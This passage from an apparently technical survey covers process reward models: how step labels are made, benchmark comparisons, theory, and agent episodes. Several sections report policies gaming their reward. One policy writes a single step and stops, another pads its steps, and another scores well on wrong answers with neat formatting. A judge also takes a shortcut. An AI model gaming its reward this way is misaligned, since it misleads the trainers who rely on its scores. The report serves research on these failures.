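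Both methods can mislabel a step by chance. Suppose a step is sound but the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations from it succeed. The chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and if they do, the sound step gets a hard label of 0. Sampling more continuations makes this error rarer, but it also makes a faulty step more likely to get a hard label of 1. The table shows the chance of a wrong hard label for this sound step and for a faulty step from which 2% of continuations still reach the right answer.

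| Step | Continuations that succeed | Wrong label, 8 samples | Wrong label, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 43% | 3% |
| Faulty | 2% | 15% | 48% |

Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off when they compared automatic labels with their own labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, and they attribute the drop to false positives. A single wrong result also sends a binary search to the wrong part of the solution. Luo and colleagues tried to limit these errors by dropping problems that were too easy or too hard for their model.

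### Success is not the same as correctness

More continuations give a better estimate of the success rate, but the success rate doesn't measure whether the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a PRM, which judges the current step, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer. Labels from continuations are training targets for a value model.

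A step's success rate doesn't always match whether the step is true. A true statement about a very hard problem may have a success rate near zero because the completer can't finish the solution, while a false statement can have a high one if the completer corrects it. After step 2 of the Qwen solution, for example, a completer might notice that cos 208° is negative while cos(−28°) is positive, return to cos 208° and reach 152. The completer can also reach the right answer through a second mistake or a guess. A stronger completer may therefore change the same step's label from 0 to 1.

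Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, sampled continuations from 1,000 steps in PRM800K and found that some of the steps people had marked as wrong still led to right answers. They therefore divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and mark the step as faulty if the ratio is 0.5 or less. Suppose the completer solves the cosine problem 40% of the time from the start and 5% of the time after step 2. The ratio is 0.125, so step 2 counts as faulty despite the occasional success. The full formula also weights each continuation by the probability the completer assigns to it. The ratio corrects for the difficulty of the problem, but it still depends on the completer.

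A success rate can be useful in itself, for instance to choose which of several unfinished solutions to continue. But a PRM trained to judge correctness isn't necessarily good at predicting success. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) used one of the Qwen team's PRMs to guide a search through partial solutions to 23 problems. The PRM's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success, and they became less reliable deeper into a solution.

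### Comparing the sources of labels

Early tests favoured automatic labels over human ones. Researchers usually tested a PRM by having it choose among complete solutions and counting how many of the chosen answers were right. Wang, Li and colleagues reported that their labels gave better results on MATH than PRM800K did. Luo and colleagues found the same for OmegaPRM, which scored 69.4% on MATH500 against 67.6% for PRM800K, with solutions from a Gemini model. But neither test checked whether the PRM could find a faulty step.

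In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team published a comparison that included both kinds of test and labels from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution and assessed its steps directly. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench.

The ProcessBench score, called F1, combines the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the exact first fault (a) with the share of sound solutions that it passes (b). F1 is 2ab / (a + b), so a model that passes every solution scores zero. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the share of chosen solutions with the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

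| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| No PRM, majority vote | – | – | 66.2 |

On ProcessBench, human labels did best with the least data. The first three rows rank in the opposite order on best-of-8, but the differences are small and none of the PRMs beat taking the most common answer.

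The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions, while the human labels cover different problems, with solutions by a different model. On GSM8K, continuations had a higher F1 than the judge (74.0 compared with 60.9), but on Omni-MATH their F1 was much lower (19.8 compared with 36.1). This fits the earlier calculation, because a completer rarely fails eight times in a row on an easy problem. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on continuations passed only 41.3% of sound solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels passed 97.1%.

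The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data was too lenient. It passed 93.8% of sound OlympiadBench solutions but located the first faulty step in only 7.4% of faulty ones. Continuation labels therefore don't make every PRM too strict, and their effect seems to depend on the completer and the problems.

Zhang and colleagues think the reversed order comes from the best-of-8 test, which gives credit for a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. A PRM can therefore lose points by correctly marking down such a solution. Continuation labels suit the test better because they predict the final answer. This explanation is plausible, but the scores span only one point, which is a small effect, and PRM800K's labels may also have transferred poorly to solutions by a Qwen model.

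More evidence comes from how each PRM's step scores are best combined. For PRMs trained on continuations, using only the last step's score chose right answers more often than multiplying all the scores, which makes sense if each score already predicts the final result. Multiplying worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

The comparison also depends on the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench. o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 87.9. Labels from a stronger judge might well have done better than the 46.5 in the table.

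### Keeping the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first fault was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 examples. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

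The two methods make different kinds of mistake, so they are less likely to agree on a wrong label. If all eight continuations from a sound step fail because the problem is hard, a competent judge will often still pass the step, and the filter will remove the solution because the two methods disagree. But the filter probably also removes many of the hardest problems, and it can't catch a fault that both methods miss.

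Filtering also affected the choice between hard and soft labels. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better, with 70.1% accuracy on their own small set of test steps compared with 63.3% for hard labels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the two did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. A soft label of 0.3 on a correct step trains the PRM to give the step a low score just because the problem is difficult. Zhang and colleagues' final models, trained with hard labels on a larger filtered dataset, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion.

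### Labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli avoid most of this noise by using problems in which a program can grade every step. They wrote planning puzzles in PDDL, a formal language that specifies the starting state, the possible actions and the goal. A planner, which is a search program that finds the shortest solution, then grades each action:

| Type of action | Grade |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
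| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone | 0.5 |
| Valid but not on any shortest route | 0.75 |
| On a shortest route | 1 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, putting a larger disc on a smaller one would get 0. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, pushing a box into the wrong corner would get 0.25 because the player can't pull it out again. Templates turn each action into an English sentence. The final dataset has 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems of 11 types. The grading doesn't require graphics processors.

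The sentences are stilted, so Pisano and Navigli mainly used them to supplement other data. Adding them to Math-Shepherd's data raised a 7-billion-parameter PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.0. Adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9. Further training of the Qwen team's strongest 7-billion-parameter PRM raised its score only from 73.5 to 73.6. Planning data helped most where the existing labels were poor, although the combined datasets were also larger.

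The 60.6 is itself higher than the 56.5 in the Qwen team's comparison, which used the same base model and human labels. Pisano and Navigli gave neutral steps their own grade, between positive and negative, and trained the PRM to predict the grade as a number. Merging neutral steps with positive ones may therefore discard useful information.

### Step scores without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, get step scores from a model trained only on whether each final answer is right. They define a response's reward in the same way as DPO does:

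r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π is the reward model, which is a language model, and π_ref is the model before this training. Training raises r for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, r is a sum over tokens, and a step's score is the sum over its tokens. If training doubles the probability of step 1 of the Qwen solution and halves that of step 2, step 1 scores +0.69β and step 2 scores −0.69β.

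Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total q after a given step is a kind of average over all the ways π_ref could continue:

q = β log(average of exp(r / β) over continuations)

This is because exp(r / β) is π(y) / π_ref(y), which is the ratio for the steps so far multiplied by the ratio for the rest of the solution. The second ratio averages exactly 1 over continuations from π_ref, because the probabilities π gives to all possible continuations add up to 1, so only the ratio for the steps so far remains.

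The value of β determines where q falls between the ordinary average reward and the maximum. Suppose 10% of continuations earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The ordinary average (the soft label) is 0.1, and the maximum (the hard label) is 1. q is 0.16 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 0.1. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the two labels should be more accurate, because soft labels tend to underestimate a step's value and hard labels tend to overestimate it.

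However, the formula holds for any pair of language models, even if π learned nothing about mathematics in training. It makes the step scores consistent with the model's own reward for the whole solution, but that reward may be inaccurate, and the penalty may not fall on the faulty step. Like a label from continuations, q estimates eventual success rather than the step's correctness.

The method's main attraction is that it takes less computing. Yuan and colleagues estimate that labelling steps with continuations and training on them takes 38.8 times as much computing as training an ORM. Their models also chose right answers more often than their own version of Math-Shepherd did, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

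Results on finding faults are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs of this kind, called EurusPRM, which scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. Both reported faults in more than half of the GSM8K solutions that had none.

Gadetsky and colleagues go further and train a PRM without step labels or reference answers. Their method relies on a language model's existing ability to recognize errors:

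1. Insert a plus sign after each step before a proposed first fault and a minus sign after the faulty step. For the Qwen solution and a proposed fault in step 2, the marks are plus, plus, minus.
2. Measure how probable the language model finds these marks, given the text before them.
3. Do this for several solutions in one long text, so that the earlier marked solutions serve as examples for the later ones.
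4. Train a PRM to propose faults that make the marks as probable as possible.

The score in step 2 has the same form as the PRM loss, but uses the language model's probabilities in place of a human label. A batch can score well simply by having the first fault in the same position in every solution, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

They compared the PRM with the language model it came from, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which judged each solution separately by the same score.

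| ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The PRM's average is 48.4, still below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human labels with a smaller model specialized in mathematics. The PRM's training solutions came from PRM800K without the labels. Lightman and colleagues had selected most of those solutions because their final answers were wrong, so the training data had already benefited from answer checking. The method could be most useful in subjects without reference answers, but developers there could not select solutions this way.

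### How well do models find the first fault?

Most PRMs available in late 2024 did badly on ProcessBench. A published PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data scored 31.5, and the best of the other open PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 42.1. General language models often did better when asked to review a solution. GPT-4o scored 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 71.5, and o1-mini scored highest at 87.9. A general model can reason at length before it answers, but a standard PRM has to score each step immediately. These scores are two years old, and much stronger reasoning models have come out since.

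Pisano and Navigli reported more recent results for small PRMs in April 2026. Among the models they compared with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best ProcessBench score was 73.6, almost the same as the Qwen team's score from January 2025. They also used PRMBench and MR-Ben. PRMBench, which other researchers built from PRM800K, tests PRMs for several weaknesses, and the best score on it was 67.5. MR-Ben covers physics, medicine, chemistry, biology and logic as well as mathematics. The best average on its test of finding the first fault was only 37.2, achieved by a model that scored 49.3 on ProcessBench.

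## Do step labels train better models than answer checks?

A first-error label can hold more information than a pass or a fail. An answer check has two possible results and a preference label has two possible winners, so each carries at most 1 bit, the information in one fair coin flip. A seven-step solution has eight possible first-error labels, one for each step and one for no error, so its label carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The five-step Qwen solution has six possible labels, or up to 2.6 bits.

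A record reaches these limits only if every label is equally likely. A verdict carries 0.81 bits on average when a quarter of responses pass, and 0.08 bits when 99% pass. A first-error label also repeats some of the information in the verdict. If the Qwen solution has already failed an answer check, the label adds only which of the five steps went wrong first, at most 2.3 bits.

More bits per record don't necessarily produce a better model. A program can check eight solutions to the cosine problem almost instantly, and at a 25% pass rate the eight results carry up to 6.5 bits in total. By comparing rollouts, GRPO also recovers some of the detail that answer checks leave out. Step labels usually reach the policy through a PRM, which introduces its own errors.

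### Early experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K in two ways. One version imitated the full solutions people had written for the dataset. The other started from five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle.

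The model trained by imitation got 22.3% of answers wrong and the model trained on answers alone got 23.5% wrong, when each gave its most common answer out of 96. Imitation needed hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, while training on answers needed one to four. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, human raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the imitation model and 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model. The raters often disagreed, so the second figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to report the fault and 31.7% if only one did.

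Besides imitation of good solutions, Uesato and colleagues tested learning from step labels. People marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. The researchers trained a PRM on these labels and an ORM on only the final answers of a much larger set of solutions. They then trained the imitation model further on solutions selected with the answer check, the ORM or the PRM.

| Selector for further training | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, choosing from 96 | Right answers with a faulty step |
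|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answer check | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ORM | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| PRM | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last two columns, where a reward model selects among the samples, the ORM and PRM runs perform almost equally. On a single attempt, the ORM run did better.

The ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its scores after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to right answers. The PRM also started as a copy of the ORM and had far fewer labelled solutions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of step labels.

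Lightman and colleagues revisited the question in 2023 with harder problems, a stronger model and many more step labels. For each of 500 MATH problems, each reward model chose one of up to 1,860 solutions. The PRM chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, while the ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On recent exams in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and taking the most common answer 61.3%.

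These two reward models were trained on different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and came from random sampling, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used their large PRM to label each solution twice, once step by step and once with a single verdict on whether the whole solution was sound. They also labelthe same solutions with an answer check. At every dataset size, small reward models trained on the step labels were best at choosing solutions, followed by those trained on the large PRM's overall verdicts and then those trained on answer checks.

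The gap between the last two suggests that it helps to mark a solution wrong when it reaches the right answer by luck, and the further gain from step labels suggests that knowing where the fault is also helps. However, the labels came from a model that had about 200 times the pretraining compute of the small models and had been trained on human step labels.

This is good evidence about selection, but Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never changed. A PRM can choose well from a fixed set of solutions and still fail once a policy is trained to maximize its scores. Even in selection, none of the PRMs in the Qwen team's later best-of-8 comparison did better than picking the most common answer.

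### What outcomes can teach in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from answer checks is not fundamentally harder than learning from step labels. The usual view was that it is, because an answer check doesn't show which steps deserve credit. They consider n stored episodes of H steps each. Every step has its own reward, but the record shows only each episode's total. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions, R, for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and applies any method that needs them.

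With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R| / δ) / n)

C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in some state to how often the old policy did. Under the bound, keeping the error fixed when H doubles requires eight times as many episodes, so the number of episodes grows polynomially with H rather than exponentially.

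C's advance is to compare single state-action pairs instead of whole episodes. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, the old policy chose between them at random, and the new policy always picks the better one. If the state is just the step number, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's is 2 for each pair the new policy picks and 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole episode.

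For language models, this advantage can disappear. The state is normally the entire text so far, so two solutions that diverge never reach the same state again. At the last step, the state-action ratio therefore equals the whole-episode ratio, and C can grow exponentially with length. The guarantee becomes useful again if a shorter description of the state, such as "cos 208° = cos n° is still to be solved", contains everything that matters. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

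Jia and colleagues also prove that, when step scores are built from outcomes, a trainer can safely reward each step by its advantage, whichever policy supplies the estimates. A step's advantage is how much it changes the expected result. Rewarding the success rate after each step can instead lead to a worse policy. Suppose that a completer's chance of solving the cosine problem is 40% at the start and then 40%, 45%, 5%, 2% and 0% after the five steps of the Qwen solution. The changes are 0, +5, −40, −3 and −2 points, which add up to −40. Any solution that ends in the right answer totals +60, however many steps it takes. Rewarding the changes therefore favours the same solutions as an answer check but puts most of the penalty on the step where the chance falls from 45% to 5%. Adding up the success rates would give the Qwen solution 92 points. Restating the problem three times at the start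 would add another 120, and the solution would then outscore a correct one written in a single step, which gets 100.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to collect its own data. They find that it can learn from totals alone with a number of episodes on the order of

C_cov · d · H³ / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. C_cov is the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide. The result also requires the candidates to include good approximations of the true rewards and values, and to be rich enough for the algorithm's updates.

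But the same paper describes a class of two-step problems in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more episodes. With a reward after each step, a learner needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of parameters in the reward function. With only the total reward, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with d. The total can hide information. Suppose the first step gives a reward of x and the second gives whichever is larger, 0 or −x. The first reward alone reveals x, but the total is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a learner that sees only the total can't distinguish between negative values of x.

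The two papers, which share three authors, don't conflict. The positive results rely on coverage. In the hard problems, step rewards help because they follow a simple formula that a learner can fit from a few examples. Adding the rewards together hides that formula. Both papers extend their positive results to preferences between whole episodes, if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this theory, preference pairs are a weaker form of outcome data, but they don't make learning exponentially harder.

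Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is more pessimistic about long solutions. The paper assumes that each step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps, so that only a share η of the signal survives it. With n episodes and an initial signal strength of Δ², outcomes are informative about steps up to roughly

log(nΔ²) / log(1/η)

steps before the end. For n = 10,000, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, that is 47 steps, and ten times as much data adds only 14 more. Sampling more rollouts in parallel doesn't help much either, because their results are correlated. Emadi notes that this setting falls outside Jia and colleagues' conditions, since coverage gets exponentially worse with length.

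How much this matters depends on the goal. If later steps erase nearly all of an early mistake's effect on the chance of success, the mistake causes few wrong final answers. It matters more if the developer wants every step to be sound. In Emadi's example, a 100-step solution with 99% accuracy per step has 99 correct steps on average but only a 37% chance of containing no error.

### When a policy trains on step scores

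A trainer has to combine a PRM's step scores into a reward, and the model being trained can exploit simple ways of doing this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the option of rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. If the PRM gives every step of a sound five-step solution a probability of 0.95, the rewards add up to −0.26. A response that stops after one such step gets a higher total, −0.05.

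Gadetsky and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with their unsupervised PRM. The policy learned to write a single correct step and stop. In the cosine problem, it would stop after subtracting 360° from 568°. A PRM trained on step labels did worse, and every model they tried exploited it, even when answer checks supplied part of the reward for 10% of the data.

Averaging the step scores instead encourages longer responses. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a weighted average of step scores to the answer check's reward, and the policy began to produce wordy, repetitive steps that raised the average. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 47.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% when trained with the answer check alone. A small Llama model scored 15.7% with the added step scores and 23.6% without them.

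Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report the largest gap in *VeriGate*. They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with an answer check and one with the product of a PRM's step scores. The answer-check copy scored 71.1% on GSM8K, and the step-score copy scored 31.2%. But with a 7-billion-parameter model and the same PRM, the scores were 92.3% and 92.0%, so training on step scores doesn't always cause this collapse.

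On a set of hard problems, the PRM's scores rose during training while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. Responses from the policy trained on this PRM averaged 0.51 when scored by it but only 0.03 when scored by a different PRM. In one example, the policy set out a geometry problem in neat numbered steps and earned a high score for a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which 43% of a policy's gain in PRM reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses. PRM errors are thus often ones that a policy can learn to trigger, and such errors do more harm than random ones.

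DeepSeek had already decided against PRMs for R1. Its 2025 report on the model gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and labels from people don't scale.
- A policy will exploit a PRM, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computing and complicates the process.

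DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking responses and guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. Later in 2025, it returned to grading reasoning when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing proofs. A proof often has no final answer to compare, so DeepSeek trained a language model to list a proof's faults and grade the whole proof, and used the grades as a reward. To discourage the grader from inventing faults, DeepSeek added a second check of whether the listed faults were real.

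### Step scores as a filter or a fallback

Other researchers kept PRMs but gave the policy less opportunity to exploit them. Ye and colleagues use step scores only to decide which rollouts to train on. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the cosine problem, three of them right, and the trainer wants to keep four. The method keeps the two right solutions with the highest average step scores and two of the wrong ones, chosen either at random or for their low scores. GRPO then uses only the answer check to reward them. High step scores therefore can't increase a solution's reward, but they still make a right solution more likely to be kept. To discourage padding, the method penalizes solutions with only one step or too many.

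| Average on five benchmarks | Answer check | Step scores added to reward | Filter right solutions only | Filter right and wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering only the correct solutions beat the answer check on all three models, by 0.7 to 3 points. It takes more computing because the trainer discards half the rollouts, but Ye and colleagues report that it still did better when the answer check had the same computing budget.

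Most of the improvement in reasoning seems to have come from training on answers rather than from filtering by step scores. Claude, Anthropic's language model, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's right answers. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed solutions, while dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of right answers with the answer check alone and 6% with the step filter. The figures before and after training come from different problems, so they are not directly comparable.

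VeriGate, from Agrawal and colleagues, instead uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. It applies ordinary GRPO to groups with both right and wrong answers. After one pass through the MATH training set, the smaller model's answers were still all wrong on 39.9% of problems. The table shows VeriGate's results, with the average over six benchmarks in the last column.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | Average |
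|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 71.1% | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only if every answer is wrong | 71.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 67.7% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 27.8% |

Most of the recovery comes from using the PRM only on groups with no right answers. VeriGate also credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares the result with the group average. If every step of a five-step solution scores 1, the steps get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a flawless last step can end up below average. Summing the scores still worked better than using each step's own score alone, which averaged 25.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and the answer check 42.0%.

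Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, use the same fallback to compare PRMs trained on different labels. Their own PRM learns from step labels and final answers together. For each step, it estimates the probability a that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability b that it repairs a faulty one. If p is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

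p · (1 − a) + (1 − p) · b

Suppose p is 0.95 before step 2 of the Qwen solution, and the false rule has a = 0.7 and b = 0, so p drops to 0.285. If the next step corrected the missing minus sign and had a = 0 and b = 0.8, p would rise to 0.857. A first-error label supervises p up to the first fault, and the final answer supervises p at the end. Because each p depends on the previous ones, the final answer also helps train the estimates for earlier steps.

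| Reward when every answer is wrong | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 59.2% |
| None (answer check only) | 63.0% |
| PRM trained on step labels | 59.0% |
| Model trained on final answers | 62.9% |
| Qwen team's PRM | 63.3% |
| Gan and colleagues' PRM, both kinds of label | 65.4% |

The PRM trained on step labels alone used a fifth of PRM800K. It left the policy no better than before training, even though it scored only groups in which every answer was wrong. The policy trained with a PRM that combined both kinds of label did better than the policy trained with answer checks alone, but its lead comes from AIME, a short competition exam, where it scored 38.9% against 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 70.7% against 70.9%.

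### Learning to check steps from outcomes

Outcome labels can also train a model to find faulty steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues trained language models to judge solutions in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The judge reads a problem and a solution, reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, and the step labels don't affect the reward. But the training algorithm, GRPO, gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it also reinforces the reasoning and step labels that come with correct predictions.

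Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2. The model scored higher than the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM but lower than o1-mini. Fan and colleagues also tried two older methods that get step scores from outcomes without written reasoning. Those methods scored 41.5 and 45.3 with a closely related base model and 197,000 solutions.

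To explain the result, Fan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the true step labels. In bits, it is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty from wrong predictions) − (uncertainty about the outcome once all step labels are known)

Suppose half the solutions are right, and the judge can't tell which without reasoning but predicts the outcome with 95% accuracy after reasoning. If the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits. The bound can never exceed 1 bit, because the outcome is either right or wrong. Locating the first fault in a five-step solution can take 2.6 bits. The bound therefore helps to explain why the judge learns to detect that a solution is wrong, but not how it learns to locate the first fault. That ability probably comes from the base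 model's existing tendency to check solutions step by step, which the training strengthens.

The experiments support this reading. Training raised a related Qwen model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give labels without written reasoning. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find faults peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it found a shortcut for predicting which answers were wrong without properly checking the steps. A version of this model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving at both tasks.

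Better fault-finding also barely improved the judge's choice of solutions. When the 4-billion-parameter judge chose among eight solutions to each problem, training raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%, though both figures beat the 67.8% from taking the most common answer. Fan and colleagues didn't test the judge as a source of reward, so their results don't show whether a policy could learn to fool it.

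The method depends on a close link between sound steps and good outcomes, and that link is weaker for agents than in mathematics. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first error in an agent's episode, the same judge improved from 43.7% to 49.1%, but another judge got slightly worse on one of the four kinds of task. If an agent fails because it never looked up a fact it needed, the record may contain no clearly wrong step to mark.

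## What does an agent's episode record that a finished answer does not?

A written solution to the cosine problem contains only text the model wrote. An agent's episode also contains text from the environment, such as test results and error messages, which depend on what the agent did earlier. If the agent damages a file in its third step, every later step takes place in a repository with a damaged file.

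### States, actions and observations

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, describe an agent's task with five components. In software repair, they are:

- **State:** the contents of every file, the installed packages and any running programs.
- **Action:** a command or an edit that the model writes.
- **Transition:** the change from one state to the next when the computer carries out the action.
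- **Observation:** the text that the agent gets back.
- **Reward:** the score, which usually comes from a terminal check on the final state.

An episode can be written as (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where q is the task and each action a is followed by an observation o. The list leaves out the environment's states because the agent never sees them in full. An agent that opens one file, for example, doesn't see a bug in another. It usually can't see the trainer's tests either.

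### A repair in nine steps

Suppose a small program is meant to take any angle and return the whole number from 0 to 180 with the same cosine. For 568 it returns 28 instead of 152, the same mistake as in the Qwen solution. The file `reduce.py` removes full turns, which leaves r = 208. The file `fold.py` then returns r if it is at most 180 and abs(180 − r) otherwise. The bug is in the second formula, which should be 360 − r. The agent can run three tests, for 568, 90 and 400.

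| Step | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the tests | 568: expected 152, got 28; the others pass | – |
| 2 | open `reduce.py` | the line that removes full turns | – |
| 3 | make `reduce.py` return 360 − r | file saved | – |
| 4 | run the tests | 400: expected 40, got 140; the others pass | – |
| 5 | restore `reduce.py` | file restored | – |
| 6 | open `fold.py` | the two formulas | – |
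| 7 | change 180 − r to 360 − r | file saved | – |
| 8 | run the tests | all pass | – |
| 9 | submit | episode ends | 1 |

The edit in step 3 turns 208 into 152, which fixes the reported bug. But it also turns 40 into 320, for which `fold.py` returns 140. An agent that submitted after step 4 would have introduced a new bug, and a terminal check that included 400 would give it 0.

The environment gives feedback in every observation, and the test results in steps 1, 4 and 8 are the most useful. The agent can act on these results, but they don't change the model's weights. The trainer gives feedback once, after step 9, when it runs its own tests on the final repository and returns 1.

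One program can supply both kinds of feedback. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs a test suite on each submitted patch, which is the agent's set of code changes. The pass or fail result becomes the reward, and the error messages go into the prompt for another attempt. A trainer can also score an error directly. *FC-SWE* assigns an advantage of −5 to any message with an invalid tool call, whatever the result of the episode.

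### What a cleaned success leaves out

As in the calculator episode, tidying the record would remove the recovery. If an editor kept only steps 1 and 6–9, the record would no longer show the agent noticing that its fix broke something and restoring the file. A model trained only on such records has no example to follow after its own first wrong edit. The cut can also remove the reason for a later step. If the agent wrote in step 6 that the fault must be in the other file after all, a reader of the edited record couldn't tell why.

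Dropping whole episodes also removes the evidence that comes from comparing attempts at the same task. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes four attempts at one software issue. Both successful agents edited files and verified the result, while the failed ones kept searching and viewing code without making a successful edit. Searching also occurs in successful episodes, so those episodes alone wouldn't show that an agent can get stuck searching.

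Comparing attempts at different tasks can be misleading, because hard tasks lead to long episodes whether or not the agent succeeds. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that every coding agent it studied took more steps when it failed, by 14% to 112%. But successful episodes were longer than failed ones on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

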